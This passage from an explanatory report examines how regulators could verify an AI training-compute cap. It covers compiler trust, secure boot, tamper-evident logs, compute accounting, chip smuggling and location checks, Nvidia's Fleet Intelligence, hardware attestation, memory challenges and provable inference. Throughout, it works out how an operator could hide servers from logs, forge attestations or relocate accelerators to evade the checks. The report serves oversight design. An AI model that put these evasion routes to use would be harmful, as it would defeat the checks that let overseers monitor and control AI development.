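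Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not create themselves, however carefully they read the source. The same trick could be hidden in other tools that handle programs, or in a processor's low-level code, where it would be even harder to find.

Thompson's attack, applied to an admission check instead of the login program, would produce a scheduler that admits jobs with a secret label, although its published source contains no such exception. The company at the invented site doesn't need this attack, because it can install a different scheduler and show the regulator the original source. The attack matters more once the verifier decides which machine code is acceptable, because the compiler could have added an exception to a file that the verifier approves after reading its source. This is a particular concern if the company supplied the compiler.

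Reproducible builds solve part of the problem. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files, because compilers and other tools insert dates, folder names and similar details. Developers can remove these differences so that anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical file. The regulator, a university and a rival company could then each build the scheduler and compare hashes. If the operator's official file differed from theirs, they would know that it was not built from the published source by the published method.

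But if all of them used the same corrupted compiler, they would all produce the same corrupted file. David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, and described it in full in a 2009 dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave like the suspect one, although its machine code will look different. The tester then uses the new compiler to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted and its builds are reproducible, the second result will exactly match the suspect compiler's executable. A hidden alteration could go undetected only if the unrelated compiler, or another tool used in the test, contained a compatible one.

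Together these methods are a good answer to Thompson's point about the compiler, because they can give a verifier strong grounds to believe that a particular file corresponds to source code people have read. Neither method can show which file is running on the site's servers, because the operator's own software would report that file's hash. Published source and reproducible builds therefore do not restrict the company on their own, but they do identify the file the verifier should insist on.

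### Secure boot under the verifier's key

Secure boot can make a server require that file. When the server starts, code built into a chip checks the signature on the first piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece the same way, and so on up to the operating system. Further checks can cover the scheduler and its settings. The whole chain of checks relies on a public key, or the hash of one, stored in the hardware.

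Google Cloud uses a version of this. Its servers check the signatures on all boot software, and a server that fails the check can't join the machines that do Google's regular work. A separate chip called Titan can also reject old versions that Google has withdrawn, even though their signatures are genuine. Google decides what software to authorize, so the system restricts Google's engineers but not Google itself. If an outside verifier held the signing key instead, much the same hardware could restrict the company. The owner of an ordinary server can usually replace its secure-boot keys, so the verifier's key would have to be one the owner can't change.

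The verifier would also have to sign only systems that deny root access to everyone at the company. Secure boot controls which software a server loads, but a standard Linux system that passes every check still lets an administrator log in as root and start a program without going through the scheduler. Researchers would need to run their own training code, which they may change several times a day, so the system would have to confine code that the verifier had never seen. One exploitable flaw in the signed software could let the company regain root access.

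Daily operations would also become harder, because every security patch and new driver for the protected layers would need the verifier's signature. The company might have to leave a known weakness open while the verifier reviewed a patch properly, but if the verifier signed updates without review, the company could slip in a change of its own. A small signed layer below the main operating system would need fewer updates and be easier to review, but it would have to control access to the accelerators by itself.

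Secure boot under an outside key is the only remedy here that can constrain the organization. It does this by relying on hardware, so the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip holding the key and believe that the operator can't tamper with the chip. Google's list of threats includes debugging tools attached to a motherboard and malicious firmware installed before delivery or by an insider. Google worries about a few rogue employees doing this, but at the invented site the verifier would have to worry about the whole company, which owns the building and can work on its servers for months without interruption.

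The company could also leave the protected servers alone and move some accelerators into ordinary ones. Most accelerators work in any compatible server, so a lock on one server doesn't stop its chips from being used in another. Roughly 990 servers could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a year. To prevent such a run, the verifier would need accelerators that don't work in unapproved servers, or a reliable count of every server that contains accelerators.

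## Logs, and machines that never appear in them

An inspector counting the servers at a site would normally start from the operator's own records. Those records can mislead if someone has changed an entry or never made one. Cryptographers have known for decades how to expose a changed entry, but a missing machine is much harder to find, because an inspector can't tell from the records alone which machines or jobs they leave out.

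### Detecting a changed entry

Most protected logs use hashes, the short fingerprints described earlier for program files. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry before it.

A toy chain with four-digit fingerprints shows the effect. Suppose a log lists the accelerator-hours of three jobs, in thousands, as 123, 967 and 48. To get each fingerprint, the computer adds the entry to the previous fingerprint, squares the sum and keeps the last four digits. It starts from zero:

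- 0 + 123 = 123, and 123² = 15,129, so the first fingerprint is 5129
- 5,129 + 967 = 6,096, and 6,096² = 37,161,216, so the second is 1216
- 1,216 + 48 = 1,264, and 1,264² = 1,597,696, so the third is 7696

Later the company changes the second entry from 967 to 67, which hides 900,000 accelerator-hours. The second fingerprint becomes 8416 and the third becomes 9296. A regulator who wrote down 7696 when the company first reported it will know that the log has changed. Without a record of an earlier fingerprint, the regulator can't detect the change, because the altered log ends in 9296 and is internally consistent.

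Squaring is far too weak for real use, because the company could bring the last fingerprint back to 7696 by also changing the third entry from 48 to 320. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different log with the same fingerprint. But this protects the log only once the fingerprint has left the company. If the company sends one to the regulator on the last day of each month, it can rewrite any of that month's entries until then.

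Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, considered an intruder who breaks into a computer and wants to erase the traces. In their scheme, the computer and a trusted outsider start with the same secret key, k1. The computer uses the key to calculate a tag for each log entry, and nobody can produce the tag without the key. At the end of each period, the computer derives a new key with a one-way function, k2 = f(k1), and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives in period 50 finds k50 and can calculate every later key, but can't recover the first 49. The intruder can't forge entries from those earlier periods, a property Bellare and Yee called forward integrity. The outsider can recalculate the keys from k1 and check all of those entries.

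Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined changing keys with a hash chain and encrypted the entries so that an intruder could not read the old ones. They accepted that nothing could protect entries made after the intruder took control. A company that runs its own data center has control before the first entry, so it can copy k1 when it installs the log and forge any tag afterwards. The changing keys would restrain the company only if they were kept inside a device it could not open.

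### Trees and witnesses

To check one entry in a hash chain, an inspector has to recalculate the chain from that entry onward, which is slow when the log is long. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) arranges the entries as the leaves of a tree instead. The computer combines the fingerprints of neighboring entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint at the top covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and the other fingerprints needed to recompute the one at the top.

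If each of the invented site's 12,500 servers made one entry an hour, the log would grow by about 110 million entries a year. A proof that a given entry is in a year's log would need about 27 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 kilobytes for an entry in a log of 80 million, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The tree also gives short proofs that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

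Crosby and Wallach assumed that the organization keeping the log might be dishonest, so their work is closer to the case of a cheating operator. But they also assumed that the entries come from separate clients, who can later demand proof that their entries are still there. A cloud company's tenants could demand this proof, and they might notice if their own jobs disappeared from the log. A company that trains its own models is the only client, and it has no reason to complain about missing entries.

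A dishonest operator could also keep two logs and show each inspector a different one. Outsiders can catch this by comparing the fingerprints they receive. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes the best-known system of this kind, which covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to a browser. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, and made false ones for Google and other sites. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public, tree-based logs, so that website owners can look for certificates they never requested. In some newer designs, independent witnesses also sign each new top fingerprint after checking that the log has only grown since the last one.

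A witness of this kind would help a regulator, because once it held a fingerprint of the scheduler's log, the company could not revise its March entries when an inspector asked about them in June. But the witness cannot check whether those entries were true when the company wrote them. If the company logs a secret training run as customer queries, the witness will still sign the log's fingerprint.

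Certificate Transparency also addresses missing entries, because the major browsers reject most certificates that arrive without signed receipts from approved logs. A false certificate that nobody has logged is therefore of little use to a criminal. An ordinary accelerator has no such check and runs unlogged jobs just as fast as logged ones.

### Leaving out a quarter of the site

Suppose that the company at the invented site gives the regulator records for 9,375 of its servers, with 75,000 accelerators, and leaves out the other 3,125 servers, with 25,000. It trains a model on the omitted machines:

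- 25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations a second
- 10^19 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 operations a day
- 10^26 ÷ (8.6 × 10^23) ≈ 116 days

For those 116 days, the company can accurately log everything that happens on the other 75,000 accelerators and send a hash of the log to ten independent witnesses every minute. Every hash matches, and the numbering has none of the gaps that deleting entries might leave, because the unlogged servers never had any entries.

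The company can also leave fewer accelerators out of the logs and run them for longer. At the same speed, *n* accelerators perform 10^26 operations in about 2.9 million ÷ *n* days. That is about 290 days for 10,000 accelerators, or a year for about 7,900, which is just under 8% of the site.

### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart's compute accounting, described earlier, tries to rule out such a run by starting from the chips. The operator declares every accelerator and accounts for its hours, and the verifier samples the account. A secret run could use at most the hours left unexplained, including those of any chips the operator did not declare:

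unexplained hours = (declared chips + undeclared chips) × hours in the period − hours the verifier has confirmed

To rule out a violation at the invented site, the unexplained hours on declared accelerators plus any hours on undeclared ones must total less than the 69 million that a run of 10^26 operations takes. Suppose the verifier confirms 95% of the 876 million hours in a year on 100,000 declared accelerators. About 44 million hours remain unexplained, so another 25 million or so on undeclared accelerators would reach the limit. About 2,900 accelerators could run that many hours in a year. If the company might have more than 2,900 undeclared accelerators, the accounting can't rule out a violation.

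Sampling is effective on the declared machines. To hide the run there, the company would have to lie about roughly 8% of the hours. If the verifier picked hours at random and could always recognize a false claim, 56 checks would have about a 99% chance of catching at least one lie. Real checks would be less reliable, so the verifier would need more of them, but still a manageable number. No number of these checks would find a run on 25,000 undeclared accelerators, however, because the verifier can only choose from declared hours. Good accounting of the declared machines may even encourage a cheating company to move its secret work to undeclared ones.

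The number of undeclared chips has to come from a source other than the operator. Inspectors could count the chips in one building, but the company might have a second building. Production and sales records are a natural place to start, because only a few companies make the most powerful accelerators and each knows how many it sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organization, suggests a central chip registry that regulators could combine with location checks.

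A registry would need to track chips until they are scrapped. Accelerators fail often, and a company that falsely reported 8% of its stock as scrapped each year, while running those chips elsewhere, would have enough for the year-long run. The verifier would have to see the scrapped chips, or at least the parts that identify them.

### How many chips have already gone missing

The scale of chip smuggling gives some idea of how far sales records are from a reliable count. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but large numbers have arrived anyway. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. Together, those chips have about as much computing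 power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

The estimate is very uncertain. The researcher, Jacob Feldgoise, says that US indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. To estimate the total, the research groups Epoch AI and CNAS used those reports to build statistical models that depend on an assumption about how much smuggling nobody has detected. Feldgoise compares this to guessing whether 50% or 90% of an iceberg is under water. If it is 50%, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if it is 90%, ten times as much.

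Even the low end matters for compute accounting, because less than 2% of 450,000 chips could do the year-long run of 10^26 operations if they were as fast as those at the invented site.

Sales records miss these chips because the maker often doesn't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and Feldgoise notes that someone can divert it at each step. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns an importer that was already under US scrutiny and had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

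### What Fleet Intelligence records

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI accelerators, now collects data from some of its customers' machines through a service called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia first presented it as optional software to help data centers find faults and save power, and stressed that the customer would install it and manage the data. It also said then that its GPUs contained no hardware for tracking them or shutting them down remotely.

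The service depends on an agent, a small program that runs on each server. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator downloads and installs the agent, creates an enrollment token (a password with an expiry date) and runs a command that connects the server to Nvidia's service. The server appears in an online inventory within about five minutes. The operator can later revoke the token and choose how long the service keeps its data (a year by default).

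Once a server is enrolled, the agent continuously sends Nvidia telemetry on each GPU's utilization, memory use, power use, temperature and errors, along with data on the rest of the server and its network connections. The inventory also lists the driver and operating system versions. A regulator could learn a good deal from genuine telemetry of this kind, since classifiers can recognize training from it.

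The service also checks the GPUs, daily or when the operator asks. Each GPU signs measurements of its firmware with a key that Nvidia built into the chip, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia supports this check on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which can still send telemetry.

For an enrolled Blackwell server, a pass is therefore good evidence that a genuine Nvidia GPU with the expected firmware responded that day. The telemetry is weaker evidence, because it comes from a program on a server where the operator has root, and Monfared and colleagues' warning about usage counters applies to it. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can confirm that it only reads data. That should reassure a customer who worries about Nvidia, but it gives a regulator less assurance about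 the customer, who could run an altered copy.

Location tracking is even weaker, as the user guide describes it. A newly enrolled server has no location until the operator assigns it to a "compute zone", a group of machines in the same data center, state or country, and the operator can choose the wrong one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses communication delays to check whether chips are in authorized places. That would be harder to fake, but the guide describes only the manual method.

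A server without the agent does not appear in the logs. The company at the invented site could enroll 9,375 servers, leave out 3,125 and pass every check for 116 days. Its dashboard would show a healthy site with 75,000 accelerators.

### The requirement of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out GPU capacity, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said this would help "combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". The tool lets these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about as many as the invented site has, and less than a quarter of the estimated number of chips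 smuggled in two years.

The service had been largely optional until then, as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* points out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance program departs from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia still has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

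Nvidia can put strong pressure on customers to adopt its Fleet Intelligence tool because it can refuse to sell to them. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia who worried that the tool would be another hurdle for honest customers. The executive would still adopt it if promising to do so helped customers get approval to buy GPUs.

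The requirement changes who must enroll, but the operator still does the enrolling. Comparing enrollment with information the operator can't edit could make the requirement more useful. If Nvidia sold 10,000 GPUs to a provider and only 7,000 ever enrolled, the provider would have to explain where the other 3,000 were. Nvidia's announcement doesn't describe such a comparison, and resellers would complicate it, but an operator couldn't defeat it by changing software on its own servers.

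Nvidia also said that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products are still where the rules permit. An inspector can see that a rack is empty even if the telemetry has been falsified. The value of the visits depends on how often they happen and whether customers know the dates in advance, but Nvidia's announcement gives neither detail. Visits to declared sites also won't reveal undeclared ones.

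None of this was meant to enforce a cap on training. A chip that stays in the right country passes, whatever it computes, and the requirement does not apply to a US company that trains models in its own data center. Compute accounting would need evidence that particular chips exist and where they are. Fleet Intelligence could help show that, but the provider would still have to account for those chips' hours.

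### Checking a chip's location from outside

Regulators could also measure a chip's location without relying on the operator's description. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification, which uses timing signals, met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory management tools did not. Based on its user guide, Fleet Intelligence looks much like an inventory tool, a category that Tavenner reports falls short on security.

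In the ping-based method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 500 kilometers and can't be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometers away. An operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

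Network equipment adds delays and routes rarely run in straight lines, which limits the method's precision. Voltgrid News, relying on a Tech Times report, gives CSET's figure as about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not to reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. The company at the invented site could move 25,000 accelerators to an unlisted building ten miles away, and their measured location might not change. The method also doesn't reveal who is using a chip, which matters when customers rent chips from abroad.

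CSET compared costs in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. It recommends a central ping-based system, with inspectors following up on suspicious results, but warns that the system's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive rather than prevent it.

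CSET recommends making one entity responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands several times. With that complete list, inspectors could investigate any chip that stops replying, whereas they would not notice a chip missing from an operator's own inventory. Many chips would stop replying for innocent reasons, such as being broken, stored in a warehouse or kept as a spare, so inspectors would need time to rule these out. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also wants a trusted third party, certified by BIS, to run the servers that send the messages and collect the results. It is not clear that Nvidia would qualify, since it earns money from every chip it sells.

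The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification for advanced chips, and its feasibility is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's own representatives had told him they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. IAPS independently concluded that a software version seemed feasible and relatively cheap in the near future.

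A ping must also identify the chip that replies. Current designs use a secret key stored on the chip, but Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access may be able to extract it. A smuggler could then put the key in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would reply promptly while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel propose recognizing each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. Their prototype identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

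## Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

A chip can also use the secret key that identifies it in a location check to sign a statement about its own firmware, as Nvidia's GPUs do for Fleet Intelligence. An operator with root can block such a statement but can't forge one, because software on the server has no access to the key. Cryptographers can produce similar evidence without a trusted chip, by mathematically proving that a particular computation took place. Either kind of evidence would challenge the argument's second premise, that only the operator's own software reports on the limit.

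### How attestation works

Attestation starts in the factory. Russinovich and colleagues describe how the maker can record a random secret in fuses inside each chip at the end of production, then collect the matching public key and issue a certificate for it. Anyone who receives a message signed with the secret can use the certificate to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

The next step, measurement, happens whenever the machine starts. Each piece of start-up software computes the hash of the next piece before running it, and the security hardware adds that hash to a protected register. The register works like the hash chain in a log. With the toy hash used earlier (add the new number, square the sum, keep the last four digits), suppose that the boot firmware measures 215, the operating system 640 and the GPU driver 38:

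- 0 + 215 = 215, and 215² = 46,225, so the register holds 6225
- 6,225 + 640 = 6,865, and 6,865² = 47,128,225, so it holds 8225
- 8,225 + 38 = 8,263, and 8,263² = 68,277,169, so it ends at 7169

If the company alters the driver and its measurement becomes 39, the register ends at 3696. The altered driver can't hide the change once it is running, because the operating system has already recorded the measurement. Software can add to the register but can't reset it without restarting the machine.

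The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number never used before, and the chip signs it together with the register's value. According to a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, IETF (2026), the nonce shows that the machine produced its evidence for the current check. Without a nonce, the company could save a good answer, load different software and keep sending the saved answer.

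Finally, the verifier checks the signature and compares the register with a reference value, which is 7169 in the toy example. Another draft, IETF (2025), adds two inputs, endorsements of the device and a policy on which results to accept. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* also separates the party that examines the evidence from the party that relies on the verdict. A regulator could do both jobs, but if it leaves the examination to the chip's maker, it has to trust the maker's server too.

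In practice, the reference values are often missing. Millions of computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records start-up measurements. But *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), a post on the security engineering blog Unmitigated Risk, says that nobody built a system for distributing the correct values at scale. It also cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of organizations named checking attestations as their top challenge with confidential computing. Reproducible builds, described earlier, could supply some of the missing values.

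### Protecting a tenant from the operator

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software, including software with root access. Intel's SGX isolates a region of one program's memory, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the protected memory, so a hypervisor that reads it sees only scrambled data. Nvidia added a similar mode to its H100 GPU. Cloud companies use the term "confidential computing" for the use of these environments with attestation.

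A hospital could use hardware attestation to train a model on patient records in the cloud. The hospital chooses the training program and knows its hash. It asks the cloud company's server for an attestation and, if the measurements match, sends the key that decrypts the records. If the company has loaded different software, the hospital doesn't send the key.

A regulator checking the operator is in a weaker position because it has nothing that the company needs for training, so a company that fails or ignores the check can keep training. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, users' devices send data only to servers whose measurements match a public log. Apple runs those servers, but it can't quietly switch to other software and still receive the data. The expiring licenses in FlexHEG, the proposal described earlier for attaching secure devices to AI chips, would give a regulator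 similar leverage.

The hospital also needs to know only that its own job ran correctly, while the regulator needs to know what the cloud company does on its other servers. Encryption could even hide a forbidden job from the regulator, because a monitoring program elsewhere on the server could not see into the protected environment where the company was running it.

### A genuine chip running a forbidden job

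Suppose the company at the hypothetical site keeps training after its run reaches the cap on day 29. On day 30, the regulator sends a nonce to each of the 100,000 accelerators, and every chip returns a valid, accurate signed statement that it is running approved firmware. The chips run the same firmware whatever the calculation is for, so their responses look the same as they did on day 28.

The regulator could ask for measurements of more software, including the training program. But that program's hash changes whenever an engineer edits a line, and the regulator would have to review each version. Even an approved program can run for too long, because the same file, with the same hash, can train a model for 28 days or for 58.

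It would be more practical to measure a small meter, a program that only counts operations and stops the chip at a limit. Attestation could then show that the meter was in place, provided the rest of the measured software left no way around it. The meter would also have to work across chips. In a site-wide run of 10^26 operations, each accelerator does only 10^21, and its total doesn't show whether those operations went into one large model or a thousand small ones.

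O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, discuss one way to connect the chips' totals to a single run, which is to have the accelerators encrypt the traffic between them. This could help verify which chips are working together and limit how many can connect. At the invented site's speeds, a group of 1,000 accelerators would take about eight years to reach 10^26 operations. The company could still try to combine groups by copying partly trained models between them, so the limit would also have to cover slower connections and storage.

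### A second site that nobody asks

A verifier can request attestations only from chips it knows about, so the 3,125 unlisted servers in the earlier example would never receive a request. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this weakness affects almost any rule that restricts the inputs to AI research, because a company can do the prohibited work on computing that nobody effectively monitors. Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses and that outside auditors check the reports.

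O'Gara and colleagues describe accelerators that work only while they have a valid license. The regulator wouldn't have to find an unlisted accelerator of this type, because it would stop working when its license ran out. Of the uses of chip-held keys discussed here, only licensing could restrain a site the verifier doesn't know about. But it wouldn't affect the accelerators that companies already own, which have no such lock.

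### An operator with physical possession

The idea of protecting a computer's contents from its owner is older than cloud computing. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX mainly for desktop uses such as copy protection, so the expected attacker was the machine's owner. But that attacker stood to gain only one film or one key, while a company that wants to break a computing cap has far more at stake and thousands of identical machines to practice on.

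In October 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from systems that use Intel's and AMD's protected environments and showed they could forge attestations. Monfared and colleagues point out that Nvidia excludes advanced physical attacks from the threats its GPUs' confidential mode is meant to withstand.

A company with an extracted key could sign whatever measurements the verifier expected. The attestation would then be no more trustworthy than the company's own logs. How many machines the company could forge attestations for with one key depends on whether the verifier knows which key belongs to which machine.

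*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organization FAR.AI on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that against a state, methods that rely mainly on attestations from inside the state's own data center are "likely to be insufficient on their own". It recommends combining them with outside measurements and with enclosures that prevent or at least record physical attacks.

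Enclosures of this kind already exist for smaller devices. IBM's 4758, a security processor that went on sale in the late 1990s, erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled through it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it gives off much more heat and needs fast connections to other chips.

A tamper-evident enclosure can be useful even if the company is able to open it, as long as opening it leaves a mark that the company can't remove. Suppose the company opened the enclosures of 7,900 of its 100,000 accelerators, enough for a year-long run of 10^26 operations. An inspector who examined 56 enclosures chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that had been opened. This assumes that the inspector's list includes every accelerator, that the inspector always recognizes the mark, and that the company can't swap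 in intact units before the visit.

### How close the hardware is

In FlexHEG, the tamper-proof enclosure would contain an extra chip called a guarantee processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that this processor would monitor all the instructions and data going to and from the accelerator, so it could count operations without counting any twice. Putting all the enforcement in one place makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures for how much the processor would slow the accelerator down.

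An alternative design would spread enforcement across the accelerator, with about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would check the license independently and control a piece of essential circuitry. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but no single enclosure would protect them. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that GPUs already have. The paper describes this as the weakest choice against a determined cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging.

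The same survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. It puts on-chip metering in the third category and cites a finding that no working prototypes exist. It also cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully and another four years to get them into enough data centers, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Meanwhile, governments may lose some of their influence over chip design, which they have largely because so few companies make advanced chips.

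Confidential computing is already on the market, but *AViD Workshop 2026* says that current versions are generally impractical for training or running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. In their report on an August 2024 workshop, O'Gara and colleagues listed protection from physical attacks, including attacks by states, as an open problem.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies a similar rating to 20 mechanisms for governing how companies run finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. But none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, and their readiness depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the models. A technology can therefore work well for customers after years of commercial use and still be unready for checking its own operator.

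### Timing and memory challenges

Monfared and colleagues designed their timed puzzles, mentioned earlier, to provide evidence that would not depend on secret keys or trusted firmware.

One puzzle resembles Bitcoin mining. The GPU tries inputs until one produces a hash below a target. The time this takes depends heavily on luck, so the verifier needs many results. Another puzzle requires a long chain of squarings in which each step depends on the one before. Adding processors doesn't shorten the chain, so the times are much more regular.

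A third puzzle uses matrix multiplication, which accounts for more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. An H100 had to multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the work. To test whether A × B = C, it chooses a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong C passes each round at most half the time, so five rounds leave at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. For matrices of this size, the full product takes about 2,200 times as many multiplications as five rounds of checking.

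In experiments, the puzzles took longer when language models ran on the same GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays. But a verifier would have to keep sending puzzles, which use electricity and slow down legitimate work.

The team's memory test interferes less. The verifier first fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment, it then sends a nonce, and the GPU must return a hash computed from both the nonce and the stored data. If someone has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, which added more than 350 milliseconds in the experiments. A 72-billion-parameter language model needed so much memory that some of the test data no longer fit on the GPU, and the answers were noticeably late. With smaller models, the test had almost no effect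 on speed or power use.

The researchers did not set thresholds or calculate how often the tests would miss a cheat or accuse an honest operator. A regulator would need these rates to judge the evidence, and they could be worse once operators began designing their work to pass the tests.

The tests also assume that the GPU being tested is the one that responds. The researchers can recognize a model of GPU from tiny differences in how it rounds numbers, but they can't recognize an individual GPU, and they accept that an identical one elsewhere could respond, such as an idle H100 in place of a busy one. This gains the company little in the memory test, because each spare H100 has room for only one set of test data. The company would need a hidden spare for every set, and it could train on those spares instead, so the result again depends on how many chips it has.

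The 20 gigabytes left free may be a bigger problem. The experiments ran models on a single GPU, whereas a large training run divides a model among thousands. With a common training method, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 16,000 gigabytes for its weights and related data, or less than one gigabyte per chip when divided among 25,000 accelerators. Each chip would also need memory for intermediate results, and the limited memory might slow the run. But a test that fills three-quarters of the memory wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

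A verifier might be able to use memory challenges without replacing a data center's hardware, which is a practical advantage over new chips. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed using memory challenges, or cryptographic proofs that a machine has erased its memory, as a basis for proving what a data center is doing.

### FlashProve

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof of computation without trusting the machine that produced it. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a customer to check that inference (running a finished model to produce replies) used the promised model, and not one that a routing service or an attacker had substituted.

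The company that runs the model first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of weights. For each reply, it can then produce a proof that the committed model generated that text. In *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, Razzaq (2026) describes the system as a zkSNARK, a type of short proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the weights stay secret.

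The principle is related to the matrix check above, in which a few random tests expose a wrong answer with much less work than repeating the calculation. The prover must commit to its working before it knows which parts the tests will cover. In an interactive version, the verifier would then choose the tests. FlashProve replaces this exchange with hash functions, so the prover can create the whole proof alone and the verifier can check it later on an ordinary processor.

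An operator with root access can change the prover program freely, but a false statement still won't pass unless the operator can break the cryptography or the verifier's software has a flaw. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

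The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and the commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 could then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, the longest the prototype accepts, was 18.78 megabytes, and checking it took 17 to 21 seconds.

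Proving a reply took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as producing it. That is a large improvement on the earlier state of the art, which *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) put at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, but it is still far too much computation to prove every reply routinely. If the invented site had the same overhead and proved everything, only about 1,050 to 1,400 of its 100,000 accelerators could serve customers, and the rest would be producing proofs.

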